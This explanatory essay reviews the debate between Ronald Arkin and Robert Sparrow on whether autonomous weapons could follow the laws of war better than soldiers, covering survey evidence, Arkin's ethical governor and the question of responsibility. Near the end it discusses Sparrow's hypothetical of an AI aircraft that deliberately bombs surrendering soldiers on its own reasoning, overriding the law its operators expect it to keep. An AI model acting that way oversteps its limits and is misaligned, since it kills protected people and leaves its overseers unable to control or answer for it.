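# Robert Sparrow and Ronald Arkin on whether robots can fight more ethically than humans

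## The laws of war and Arkin's claim that robots could keep them better

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, disagree about whether robots could fight wars more ethically than human soldiers do. Arkin argues that autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each attack, could one day comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do, and that fewer civilians would die as a result. Sparrow doubts that anyone can program ethics into a machine. He also thinks that outperforming human soldiers is the wrong test, because killing by robot disrespects the people it kills. That objection would remain even if engineers built a robot that complied with the laws of war better than soldiers do.

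In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin defines autonomy narrowly, as the ability to pick out and attack a target without further human intervention once someone has assigned the task. He sets aside the philosophers' sense of the word, which implies free will and moral agency. By his definition, simple autonomous weapons already exist. His examples include anti-tank mines, the Patriot air-defence missile and the Phalanx, a gun on US warships that can find, track and fire on a target by itself.

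Such a weapon would have to follow the rules of *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that governs how a war is fought, as opposed to whether a state may go to war at all. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, contain corresponding rules. Suppose that a sniper is firing on a patrol from the roof of a farmhouse while a family shelters on the ground floor. Distinction is the rule that soldiers may aim attacks only at combatants and military objects, so the patrol may shoot at the sniper but not at the family. Proportionality is the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage sought. It would apply if the patrol considered bombing the house, because that could kill the whole family to stop one sniper. If the sniper surrenders or is unconscious from a wound, he is *hors de combat*, out of the fight, and the patrol may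 no longer attack him.

An autonomous weapon in the patrol's place would have to get all of this right with nobody checking. Telling the sniper from the family is at least partly a matter of perception. Proportionality is harder to automate because it requires weighing lives against military gain, and there is no agreed way to compare them.

Sparrow and Arkin's exchange ran for about a decade. In "Killer Robots" (2007), Sparrow asked who could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon. Arkin published the book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* in 2009 and condensed its argument into an article, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, in 2010. Sparrow set out his doubts in an interview published the same year. The two debated in public at Georgia Tech in late November 2013, and *Debating Killer Robots* (2013), a commentary critical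 of Arkin, described the event a few days later. Sparrow later published papers on whether machines could recognise surrender (2015) and on respect for the enemy (2016).

### Six reasons to expect better conduct

Arkin assumes that wars will continue and that armies will use autonomous robots in them, though he would prefer that neither were true. He asks whether those robots could keep the laws of war as well as soldiers do under comparable circumstances, or better. Because the standard is how soldiers behave, a robot that sometimes kills the wrong person can still meet it. Arkin gives six reasons for thinking that a robot eventually will.

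Arkin's first reason is that a robot does not need to preserve itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether the man walking towards a checkpoint is a farmer or a bomber has a strong motive to fire early, since waiting may be fatal. A commander can accept the loss of a robot, so its designers can make it hold fire until the identification is good enough. This is probably the strongest of the six reasons, because it does not depend on machines seeing better than people do. A robot with mediocre sensors would still do less harm if it held fire when its identification was uncertain, provided that it could detect the uncertainty. The advantage shrinks when the robot has people to protect, as when it guards a convoy, because waiting puts them at risk and commanders will want it to shoot sooner.

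Arkin also expects robots to carry sensors better suited to a battlefield than human eyes and ears, such as wall-penetrating radar and acoustic and seismic detectors. These would help to find people, but it is less clear that they would help to identify lawful targets, since a radar image of a man behind a wall does not show whether he is an active fighter, a fighter who has given up or a hostage. An army could also send the same image to a soldier and let the soldier decide whether to attack.

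Arkin's third reason is that engineers can build robots without fear, and without the anger and frustration that cloud a soldier's judgement. He quotes the philosopher Michael Walzer, who wrote that fear and hysteria are "always latent in combat" and push soldiers towards criminal acts.

A related failing is what psychologists call "scenario fulfillment". People under stress tend to fit new information into the story they already believe, and they distort or ignore whatever contradicts it. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In the 2010 article, citing the political scientist Scott Sagan, he writes that people believe scenario fulfillment was partly responsible. In his later essay, he states more firmly that such failings led to the disaster. The case illustrates a human error that a machine need not share, but it does not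 show that a machine given the same confusing information would have held fire.

Arkin's fifth reason is that a computer can combine reports from many remote sensors and intelligence sources before it fires, far faster than any person could. He quotes a military writer's forecast that coming weapons will be too fast, small and numerous for humans to direct. If the forecast is right, armies will have a motive to hand decisions to machines whether or not the machines decide more lawfully. It is therefore stronger evidence that armies will use autonomous weapons than that those weapons will follow the law better.

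The last reason is that a robot working alongside soldiers could watch how everyone behaves and report violations. Arkin thinks that its mere presence might restrain people. This is plausible, but an unarmed robot or a camera could also serve as a witness.

From these six reasons, Arkin concludes that if robots came to keep the law better than soldiers do, fewer civilians would die, and there might then be a moral duty to use them. He compares this with the position that Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation, has taken on precision-guided bombs in cities. However, all six reasons describe what designers could build, and Arkin has measurements of soldiers but none of a machine's conduct.

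### What the Army's survey found

Arkin's evidence on how human soldiers behave comes mostly from the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The commanding general in Iraq had asked for a study of the troops' mental health, and the team added questions about ethics for the first time in the series. Between August and October 2006, it surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines anonymously and also held focus groups.

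About 10 per cent of the troops reported mistreating noncombatants, by damaging Iraqi property or hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary. Those who had high levels of anger or combat exposure, or who screened positive for a mental health problem, were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

| Statement | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
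| Agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |

The Army's accounts confirm the main numbers. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), the Army's announcement, gives the 10 per cent figure and the definition behind it, and the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards* gives the 47 and 38 per cent figures. The 17 per cent figure also appears in a summary by Human Rights First, an advocacy group, and the torture figures come from the Associated Press.

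Arkin's figure of 45 per cent is less secure than the others in the table. It implies that about 55 per cent of soldiers would report a comrade for harming an innocent person, but Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, put the share in the same survey at 44 per cent. On either figure, a large share of soldiers would stay silent, which is why Arkin's argument about robot witnesses has force.

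### How far the survey supports him

The survey shows that a substantial minority of troops in a hard war admitted to breaking rules they had been taught, and that their attitudes often fell short of their orders, but not how often they killed unlawfully. The follow-up report by the Mental Health Advisory Team (2008) lists the five questions about conduct, which cover insulting or cursing noncombatants, needlessly damaging property, needlessly hitting or kicking someone, and "modifying" or "ignoring" the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. None is about shooting a civilian. Most of the misconduct behind the headline figure was damage to property. Among soldiers in 2006, Warner and colleagues report 13 per cent for damaging property and 6 per cent for hitting or kicking. (The 13 per cent is hard to reconcile with a combined figure of 10 per cent, which is best read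 as a round number.) An autonomous weapon would mostly replace a soldier's decision to fire, and the survey provides very little evidence about that decision.

The attitude figures are even weaker evidence of behaviour. The Mental Health Advisory Team itself said that social psychologists have found the direct link between attitudes and conduct to be "quite weak", and its ethics questions used scales that nobody had validated. The answers are also self-reported, so some soldiers will have hidden what they did, and a few may have exaggerated it. Officials told the Associated Press that they had picked the units with the most exposure to combat, so the sample was not typical of the whole force.

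The evidence on the causes of misconduct supports Arkin more. In the 2007 survey, soldiers who screened positive for depression, anxiety or acute stress reported more misconduct, even after the team adjusted for time spent off base. Among junior male soldiers who had been in Iraq for nine months and spent 24 hours a week off base, the adjusted rate of needless property damage was 19.1 per cent for those who screened positive and 9.9 per cent for the rest. Warner and colleagues found that the frequency and intensity of combat predicted misconduct best, and that post-traumatic stress disorder was not a significant predictor once they controlled for combat. Both results fit Arkin's general idea that fighting itself wears down a person's conduct, which presumably would not happen to a robot.

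Arkin also concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal human beings to keep the laws of war amid the horror of battle, "even when trained". Warner and colleagues have evidence against this. In the winter of 2007–08 an infantry brigade in Iraq took a short ethics course, 60 to 90 minutes of film clips and discussion led by the soldiers' own leaders. Before the course, 54 of 397 randomly sampled soldiers (13.6 per cent) reported needlessly damaging property. In a second sample about three months after it, 21 of 421 did (5.0 per cent). The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent. The study had no untrained comparison group over the same months, and the soldiers may simply have learned which answers to give. Even so, it suggests that a short course can improve soldiers' conduct. Any future robot would have to behave better than well-trained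 and well-led soldiers, which is a higher standard than the troops of 2006 set.

*Debating Killer Robots* raises a different objection, pointing out that the atrocity records Arkin uses cover only what went wrong. When a soldier sees a child with a toy gun and does not shoot, nobody writes it down. The commentary compares this to deterrence, where only the failures are visible.

The objection applies only in part to the 2006 survey, because the survey also shows how many troops reported no mistreatment of the kind it counted, about 90 per cent. It applies more strongly to Arkin's historical material. He cites a study of Vietnam veterans in which every man who had been in heavy combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. That measure counts witnesses together with killers, so one massacre in front of a company could add a hundred men to the count. Some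 of his own sources also suggest that soldiers show restraint. He reports the Army historian S. L. A. Marshall's finding that only 15 per cent of the men in one group of 400 had fired at enemy positions in an engagement, though 80 per cent had had the chance. Later historians have disputed Marshall's numbers. If they are even partly right, human reluctance to kill has also protected people, and a robot built without fear or anger would lack that reluctance unless someone found a way to build it in.

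The comparison requires knowing how often soldiers and robots, in the same kind of fighting, attack wrongfully out of all the occasions when they could attack. The survey doesn't give this rate for soldiers, and Arkin had none for robots. He describes his laboratory's work as "baby-steps", with a prototype tested only in simulation.

### The limits Arkin sets

Arkin does not believe that a robot will ever be perfectly ethical in battle, only that it can do better than people. In the later essay he calls the goal attainable, "but not soon and not easily", and he confines it to narrow, well-defined situations in which robots would serve beside human soldiers. He has wars between states in mind, and says that ethical robots are not a short-term prospect for counterinsurgency. But his best numbers on human misconduct come from a survey in Iraq, a counterinsurgency in which fighters lived among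 civilians. The survey does not show whether soldiers behave as badly in the open, conventional fighting where he would use robots first, and he does not close this gap in his argument.

Arkin is also more cautious about policy than his reputation suggests. In *Lethal Autonomous Robots*, a talk at UNSW Sydney, he objected to being called a proponent of lethal weapons of any type. He supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, and says he is not averse to a ban if someone can explain exactly what it would prohibit and convince him that civilians would be better off.

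Arkin's 2010 article ends with the problems he had yet to solve. Robots would need far better perception to tell combatants from noncombatants, and the later essay adds that they would need to recognise people who are *hors de combat*. Engineers would need a way to guarantee that a robot's behaviour stays within fixed ethical limits, and to adjust those limits if it broke them. Someone would have to settle in advance who is responsible for what the machine does. The laws of war, written for human readers, would also have to become rules that a computer can apply in real time. Arkin's attempt at this is the ethical governor, software that checks a proposed lethal action against coded rules and blocks it if it breaks one.

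## The ethical governor and Sparrow's objections to it

The ethical governor sits between the software that decides what a robot will do and the motors and weapons that do it. Arkin named it after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. His group at Georgia Tech had a working prototype by 2009, and the US Army funded the work. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin's (2009) final report to the Army Research Office, describes the aim as an artificial "conscience" for robots. The governor is simpler than that phrase suggests, because it only reviews attacks that other software proposes and can block them or change how the robot carries them out.

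### How the governor decides

The robot's controller responds to a situation S_i by proposing a response, which Arkin writes as ρ. He writes the set of everything the robot could do as P, and the subset of lethal responses that would break a rule as P_l-unethical. The governor has to ensure that the robot never carries out a response in that subset (ρ ∉ P_l-unethical). If a proposed attack belongs to P_l-ethical, the subset of permissible lethal responses, it can go ahead. Otherwise the governor replaces it with the null response, which in the prototype means that the robot holds fire and resumes its mission.

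Nobody could list the members of these sets in advance, so the governor uses a set of rules, C, to determine which set an attack belongs to. Each rule is a constraint c_k, where k is its number. The prohibitions form the subset C_Forbidden and the obligations form C_Obligate. Rules that encode the laws of war are stored in a long-term memory, which nobody can change without two-key permission. The rules of engagement for a particular mission are stored in a short-term memory. Every rule has a description in plain English and a logical formula. The formula for the rule that protects cultural sites is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", so the prohibition applies if the robot has identified its target and the target is close to a landmark.

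The robot needs facts about the scene to apply the formulas. Its perception system supplies a pair (p, λ) for each relevant object, where p is the class it assigns to the object, such as combatant or noncombatant, and λ (lambda) is how certain it is of that class. Before the mission, people set a threshold τ (tau) for each class. The robot may not attack while λ is below τ, though it can manoeuvre for a better look.

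Once the target passes the threshold, the governor checks the prohibitions in C_Forbidden and stops the attack if any of them applies. If none does, it checks C_Obligate for at least one rule that requires the attack. If it finds none, the robot holds fire, even though the attack would break no rule. In a 2017 chapter for UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, Arkin explains that this obligation comes from a human commander.

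An attack that passes both checks goes to a program that estimates collateral damage, the unintended harm to civilians and their property. The program starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries different release positions, discarding any that would break a prohibition. It estimates the damage to buildings and the number of people hit for each remaining position, and keeps the least harmful one. It then compares that harm with a limit that depends on the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5. The robot may cause no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. If the harm exceeds the limit, the program tries a less powerful weapon. If no available weapon keeps the harm within the limit, the governor blocks the attack.

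Whenever the governor blocks an attack, it notifies the robot's planning software and the human operator of the rule that prevented the attack, so that either can look for another plan.

### A convoy beside a hospital

The group tested the governor in MissionLab, its own robot simulator. In one scenario, a simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs finds an enemy convoy inside a zone where it may attack. A hospital is just to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The controller proposes an attack because the group had programmed it to attack every enemy it identified. No prohibition applies to the convoy, and the mission's rules require the drone to attack convoys.

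The choice of weapon is harder. Against a small convoy, the group rated the Hellfire missile as 20 per cent effective and the GBU-12 bomb as 90 per cent. But the bomb could injure civilians up to 2,000 feet away, compared with 20 feet for the missile. The program starts with the bomb and rejects release positions from which the blast would damage the hospital or the apartment building. When it finds a position that spares both, the governor lets the drone drop the bomb, although the blast may kill whoever is in the taxi.

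The taxi's occupants count as an acceptable loss because the convoy has a military necessity of 2, which permits low collateral damage. Arkin and his colleagues describe the values in that table as purely hypothetical and use them only to illustrate the method, but the example shows that people make the moral judgement when they fill in the table. They decide how many civilian deaths a convoy is worth, and the governor then finds the least harmful way of acting on their decision.

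The scenario also starts with the convoy, the hospital and the taxi correctly identified. The group acknowledges that it is a major assumption that robots will be able to recognise targets accurately, and know how certain they are, in the confusion of war. The simulation therefore tests whether the rules produce the intended result when the facts are correct. It doesn't measure how often a robot would make mistakes if it had to establish the facts itself. Arkin seems to have given this problem more weight over time. His 2007 technical report ended with a list of "daunting problems remaining", which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008). The list did not include target recognition, but Arkin added it to an otherwise almost identical list in 2010.

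### What the robot would have to understand

In the 2010 interview *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, Sparrow called programming ethics into weapons "an obvious non-starter". He said Arkin had been extremely kind to him on a visit to Georgia Tech, but the project could seem plausible only on a "particularly narrow and mechanical view of ethics". His fuller argument, in *Robots and respect* (2016), starts with perception.

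A governor can apply its rules only to what the robot has recognised. Sparrow points out that a robot replacing the drones that were hunting armed men in Afghanistan would have to tell an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, while moving and in bad light. It would also have to find and count the unarmed people nearby, including children, to estimate collateral damage. The threshold τ offers some protection, but only if λ is accurate. If the robot assigns 99 per cent certainty to an umbrella being a rifle, it will pass the threshold and apply every later rule to the wrong facts. Sparrow accepts that better computer vision might make these problems manageable, and the technology has improved a great deal since he wrote.

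Sparrow's next objection would hold even if a robot's sensors were perfect, because whether a target is lawful often depends on its situation and on what people intend. An enemy tank is normally a lawful target, but in the interview Sparrow gives three cases in which it might not be: the crew has surrendered, the tank is too badly damaged to be a threat, or it has "recently started towing a bus full of school children". In his later paper he adds that men in some countries carry weapons as a matter of honour, that children climb on old tanks in playgrounds, and that peacekeepers or neutral troops may be in the area.

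Proportionality and necessity, the rule against using more force than the military aim needs, require an attacker to consider even more, including what destroying the target would achieve, whether there is a less harmful way to achieve it, and whether another chance will come. The governor receives most of this as a single number for military necessity. This is sensible if a commander chooses the number well and nothing important changes afterwards. But if the enemy begins to retreat an hour into the mission, destroying the convoy may no longer matter much, and the robot would need to understand the battle to detect that the number was out of date.

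Sparrow finds it difficult to imagine a computer making such judgements without human-level general intelligence. This is a forecast about technology, and he allows that a sufficiently intelligent machine could make them. His objection is good against a governor made of a few dozen formulas, but weaker against software that engineers may build later.

### Enforcing the law without understanding it

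Sparrow's deepest objection is that ethics is a "realm of meanings". Intentionally killing someone is murder, except in cases such as self-defence or combat between soldiers, and anyone who applies those exceptions has to understand intention, rights, legitimacy and justice. Sparrow thinks that even a complete list of exceptions would not explain why murder is a great evil, because understanding that requires grasping its place among our other moral and emotional responses. He also thinks that Arkin treats ethics as a set of clear rules, clearly ranked for when they clash, whereas philosophers have produced only sketches of such systems and still argue about them; he said in the interview that nobody has managed to "algorithmatise" ethics.

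Arkin's best reply is that the governor does not need to do ethics in this sense. In *Counterpoint* (2015), an essay against an immediate ban, Arkin restricts robots to what he calls bounded morality, which means they keep to moral standards in the situations engineers designed them for, "and not in a more general sense". His examples are clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. Engineers would not have to choose between rival moral theories either. In his chapter for UNODA, he says just war theory is the agreed basis for ethical behaviour in battle, and the governor enforces prohibitions drawn from existing law.

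This answers much of the objection about meanings. A speed limiter keeps a lorry within the legal limit without understanding why speeding is dangerous, and a governor could likewise prevent unlawful attacks without understanding why murder is evil. Words like "conscience" invite Sparrow's criticism, and he is right that such a machine would not be an ethical agent, but the people it spared would be just as safe as if it were one.

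The objection from context still applies, however, because applying the law requires judgement. Whether civilian harm is "excessive" cannot be measured the way a lorry's speed can. Arkin concedes in the same chapter that ethical rules are usually abstract and often conflict, and that their terms can mean different things in different contexts. Narrow missions help only if they exclude the difficult cases, and some of his examples do not. A robot clearing rooms would meet frightened civilians, wounded fighters and people trying to surrender at close range. A robot countering snipers could face the farmhouse with the family on the ground floor. Guarding a demilitarised zone that civilians rarely enter fits his argument much better.

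One way to avoid judgement is to make the prohibitions absolute. *Debating Killer Robots* reports that in the 2013 debate Arkin discussed a "school bus detector", which would stop a robot from firing at anything that looked like a school bus. The commentary objects, without attributing the point to Sparrow, that the enemy would then hide in school buses. It adds that the law's protection is not absolute, since a place of worship can become a lawful target if a sniper uses its bell tower.

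Another of the group's simulated scenarios has the same weakness. The drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. The underlying legal rule forbids attacks on cultural property, but the formula rules out attacking anyone near it, so an enemy who worked this out could avoid attack by assembling in cemeteries.

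An overly broad prohibition at least errs on the side of not killing, and Arkin could accept that some missions would fail as a result. But once fighters travel in school buses, human soldiers on the same battlefield may start to suspect every school bus, which puts children at risk. The programmers could add an exception for buses in military use, but the robot would then again need judgement to work out who was using the bus and why.

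### Asking a human

Arkin also wants robots to have "runtime human overrides", so that a person can intervene during a mission. Each rule in the governor's design has a switch that marks whether it is active, and the same switch can record an operator's override, so a person could presumably remove a prohibition as well as stop an attack. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion program that advises operators, before the mission, of their responsibility for sending the robot out. In an online survey that Arkin reported, 59 per cent of respondents thought that an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. Most respondents were young men with a lot of computer experience, so they were not a cross-section of the public.

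Sparrow considers two versions of human oversight. In one, an operator watches the robot's reasoning and steps in when it is about to do wrong. In the other, the robot asks for instructions when its programming cannot settle a case. He objects that both sacrifice the main military advantages of autonomy: reacting faster than people can and operating where communications fail. The objection shows that armies will be tempted to drop oversight, not that oversight is a bad idea. In the 2010 interview he called the promise that there will always be a human in the loop a "politically expedient fiction". The robot loses most of autonomy's advantages if it must wait for permission. A robot that acts unless someone stops it loses less speed and can carry on without a radio link, but nobody can stop it when the link is down.

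Sparrow also argues that a machine that judges badly cannot detect when it needs help, because recognising a hard ethical question takes as much judgement as answering it. I think this is too strong as a general claim about judgement.

A student who cannot translate a sentence can still notice a word she doesn't know. Similarly, a robot could ask for help whenever λ was low or the scene was unlike those in its training. But the argument does hold for confident mistakes, because a robot that identified an umbrella as a rifle with high confidence would not ask for help.

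### Recognising surrender

Under the governor's code, if a target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies the target as a noncombatant and tells friendly forces to take a prisoner. The code does not specify how the robot would detect either condition. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) argues that this would be hard even for a robot that could reliably tell military objects from civilian ones.

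Signals of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, so the robot cannot rely on spotting a white flag. Sparrow thinks it has to recognise intentions. A soldier who surrenders intends to stop fighting and to put himself under the enemy's control. He also intends the enemy to see this, and he intends to make it so plain that the enemy would be negligent not to notice.

Some soldiers will fake surrender to gain an advantage, a form of perfidy that the laws of war forbid. If a robot spares everyone who signals surrender, troops can signal whenever it approaches and resume fighting once it has gone, but a robot that doesn't always accept the signal will kill people who meant it. The robot probably can't take prisoners, and Sparrow notes that soldiers who surrender to it in good faith might be entitled to rejoin the war if nobody comes to collect them. He doesn't say how reliable a robot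 would have to be, but he expects that in some settings machines will for years fall short of even what soldiers manage in practice.

Sparrow finds no complete solution to the problem of recognising surrender. A robot that attacked only other robots would never kill a surrendering soldier, but armies would have little reason to buy it. If it attacked only units that were firing, enemy troops would learn to stop firing when it came near. Tanks, ships and aircraft could carry radio beacons that signal surrender, but insurgents are unlikely to have them. If robots accepted no other signal, a soldier who had lost his beacon could not surrender to them.

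Even so, Sparrow does not think that a weapon must always be able to recognise surrender. The question rarely arises with submerged submarines, or with aircraft in flight, which have no widely agreed way to surrender. The duty to respect surrender also does not rule out a weapon on what he calls a tight leash, which strikes soon after launch and chooses among a few targets already under observation, because the person who launches it can check that none of them is surrendering. Sparrow compares this to firing a torpedo, which may take many minutes to arrive. If the ship surrenders before the torpedo hits, its destruction is a tragedy but not a war crime.

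A weapon that operates for a long time without supervision is more troubling. Sparrow's example is an unmanned submarine that hunts all military shipping across a wide area. Nobody has checked whether the ship it attacks has surrendered, and the submarine cannot check either. Sparrow remains "conflicted" about whether this risk is acceptable if the submarine rarely encounters surrendered ships. He takes that argument seriously, but suggests that an attacker may owe reasonable precautions to each person under attack, in which case a low average risk is not enough. His distinction between shorter and longer unsupervised operation also helps in assessing the governor, because the longer a robot operates after launch, the less likely its commander's settings are to fit the situation.

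### Where Sparrow thinks robots could comply

Despite these objections, Sparrow accepts that autonomous weapons could distinguish targets reliably in restricted domains, where civilians are few and military targets are easy to recognise. For example, there are few civilian objects that an anti-submarine weapon could hit by mistake. Aircraft in combat, artillery that is firing and air-defence systems are relatively easy to identify, and tanks and warships usually have distinctive shapes and radar and heat signatures. He writes that it "simply looks false" to claim that robots will never reliably tell military from non-military targets in these domains, and that they might even do it better than people.

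The concession has limits, because a warship that needs its whole crew to stay afloat is no longer a threat but may look the same on radar as one that can still fight. The robot must also avoid attacks that serve no military purpose. Sparrow thinks commanders could reduce this risk by confining the robot to a defined area where destroying any military object would be justified. But he thinks the problems are unlikely to be solved in the foreseeable future for robots fighting insurgents or infantry in cities.

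Sparrow's later position develops his earlier view more than it reverses it, since he had already made an exception in 2010 for weapons that fire back at enemy artillery. It also brings him close to Arkin, who would use robots in wars between states and not against insurgents. They differ over missions such as clearing rooms, and that difference matters for Arkin's humanitarian argument because the domains in which Sparrow expects robots to comply have few civilians. Robots there could prevent only a small share of the deaths Arkin wants to prevent. To save many more, they would have to work among civilians, where recognising lawful targets is hardest. In a 2017 chapter for UNODA, Arkin estimated that ethical software of this kind was probably a decade or two away from use in battle.

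## Whether fewer civilian deaths would make robot killing acceptable

If Arkin's prediction came true and an army had robots that killed fewer civilians than its soldiers would on the same missions, Arkin would see a strong case for using them, and perhaps a duty to use them. Sparrow would still object. He thinks that an army can't excuse wrongful deaths by pointing out that soldiers would cause more, that there may be nobody to hold responsible when a robot commits a war crime, and that sending a machine to kill people disrespects them.

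### Two civilians or three

Arkin compares robots with soldiers as they actually behave. Sparrow replies in *Robots and respect* that this is arguably "entirely the wrong standard". Because innocent lives are at stake, he suggests that the standard for protecting civilians from deliberate or negligent attack should be perfection. He argues that someone who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants could not justify it by pointing out that others in similar circumstances typically kill three.

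This is surely right about the person who does the killing. The deaths in the example are unlawful, unlike the incidental deaths that proportionality sometimes permits, and no court would acquit a soldier because his comrades were worse. But a commander deciding whether to send soldiers or robots faces a different choice. Suppose the mission involves killing 100 enemy fighters. At the rates in Sparrow's example, soldiers would wrongfully kill 30 civilians and robots would wrongfully kill 20. The commander can't call the 20 deaths acceptable, but he has a strong reason to send the robots, because ten fewer civilians would die.

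Sparrow argues that only a consequentialist, who judges the choice solely by the number of civilians killed, can defend using a machine that will predictably break the rules. That seems too strong. If two infantry companies had these records, nearly everyone, including people who believe that civilians have an absolute right not to be attacked, would want the commander to send the company that killed fewer civilians.

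Sparrow's best answer is that soldiers can obey. A commander can order all of them to spare civilians and reasonably expect them to do so, even if some will fail. If he sends a robot with a known error rate, he accepts its errors in advance. This difference matters when a court assigns blame, but much less to the civilians. And a commander who knows that his troops will kill three civilians for every ten fighters doesn't escape responsibility by telling the troops not to. Sparrow's example therefore shows that a robot's wrongful killings remain wrong, but not that choosing the safer weapon is wrong.

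The example does show that doing better than soldiers can't be the only test. If both options are bad enough, the commander should call off the attack. Arkin seems to agree. Georgia Tech's *It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations* reports that he told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2014 that armies should not deploy such systems unless the systems can comply with international humanitarian law. He added that the systems should be able to outperform human combatants ethically. On this version of his view, an army can't use a robot's advantage over soldiers to excuse breaking the law.

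Robots could also kill fewer civilians than human soldiers on each mission, as Arkin predicts, and still leave more civilians dead overall. Sparrow argues that robotic weapons make war more likely, because leaders can use force without risking their own troops' lives. An extra war could easily kill more civilians than better targeting saved. He notes that the same is true of remotely piloted drones, so the objection is not specific to autonomous weapons. Arkin still has to take it seriously, because his own argument is also based on the number of lives saved.

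### Whether civilians could consent

Some defenders of robotic weapons appeal to the wishes of the people at risk. Sparrow's example is Brian Williams, who argued in a 2013 book on the CIA's drone war that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes on al-Qaeda to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. If civilians would choose the robots, protecting those civilians seems an odd reason not to use robots.

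Sparrow calls the argument that civilians would rationally choose to face robots a red herring. The civilians may have done nothing to bring the war about, and may even have voted against the government that did. The attacker in effect tells them to accept the risk from robots or face a greater risk from soldiers. Choosing the robots may be rational, but Sparrow thinks consent under such a threat hardly justifies going ahead. He says any force the argument has comes from the lower number of deaths.

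He is right that the choice can't justify the attack, but it could still affect how an army carries out an attack that is justified on other grounds. A patient who needs an operation did not choose to be ill, but her surgeon should still consider which procedure she prefers. Similarly, an army that has to fight in a town has some reason to use the method the residents would choose, out of respect for them as well as to reduce deaths.

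However, the evidence from Pakistan only weakly supports autonomous weapons. People were flying those drones remotely, so preferring them to the army doesn't show that anyone would accept a machine choosing the targets. In most other wars, nobody will have asked the civilians, so the argument will depend on guessing what they would say.

### Who is responsible for a robot's war crime

Sparrow's argument about responsibility came earlier. In *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, Sparrow (2010) recalls that he was writing about the ethics of robot pets such as Sony's Aibo when he became aware of how much robotics research the military funded. This led him to write *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007).

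Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the bombing would frighten other troops, and not because it malfunctioned or misread the scene. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face the charge when an AI does it.

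Sparrow thinks that someone must be answerable for the deaths in a just war, especially the deaths of civilians. Otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin", and their families never learn who was responsible or why. Courts also can't deter war crimes if they have nobody to prosecute. Sparrow accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents. A weapon fails his test only if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.

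The designers would be responsible if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk by using it. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that its designers could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander looks like a better candidate for blame, because armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, a court would be punishing the commander for a decision he did not control.

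Sparrow thinks a court could punish a robot only if the robot could suffer, and only if we would feel we had wronged it if we later learned it was innocent. Such a robot would be a moral person. Losing it in battle would be as serious as losing a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending a robot instead.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make real decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control what they do, yet children can't bear full moral responsibility either. He expects robots to be in the same position for the foreseeable future, which creates what later writers call a responsibility gap. An army could declare that the commander is always responsible, but Sparrow thinks this risks a grave injustice to the commander. If the army holds no one responsible, it wrongs the people the robot kills.

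Sparrow thinks a version of the problem would remain even if armies resisted the temptation to drop human approval. A pilot who makes the final decision may rely on a display in which an AI has labelled the other aircraft as friendly or hostile. If the label is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame.

The comparison with child soldiers may help Arkin. Most people would put much of the blame for a child soldier's killings on the adults who armed him, because they knew the danger when they sent him. An officer who sends a robot can know the danger too, because an army could be confident that its robots killed fewer civilians than its soldiers only if it had tested them, and the tests would give it some idea of how often they went wrong. The officer could then be held responsible for imposing that risk, even if he could not foresee which person the robot would wrongly kill. This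 reply works less well for Sparrow's imagined aircraft, which commits an atrocity that no test had predicted.

### The debate at Georgia Tech

Sparrow and Arkin argued about responsibility in person on 18 November 2013. The debate question was whether lethal autonomous robots are ethical, according to Georgia Tech's *TechDebate on Lethal Autonomous Robots on YouTube* (2013). The debate was the first in a public series on new technologies, according to *Georgia Tech "TechDebate"* (2013) from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sparrow helped to found.

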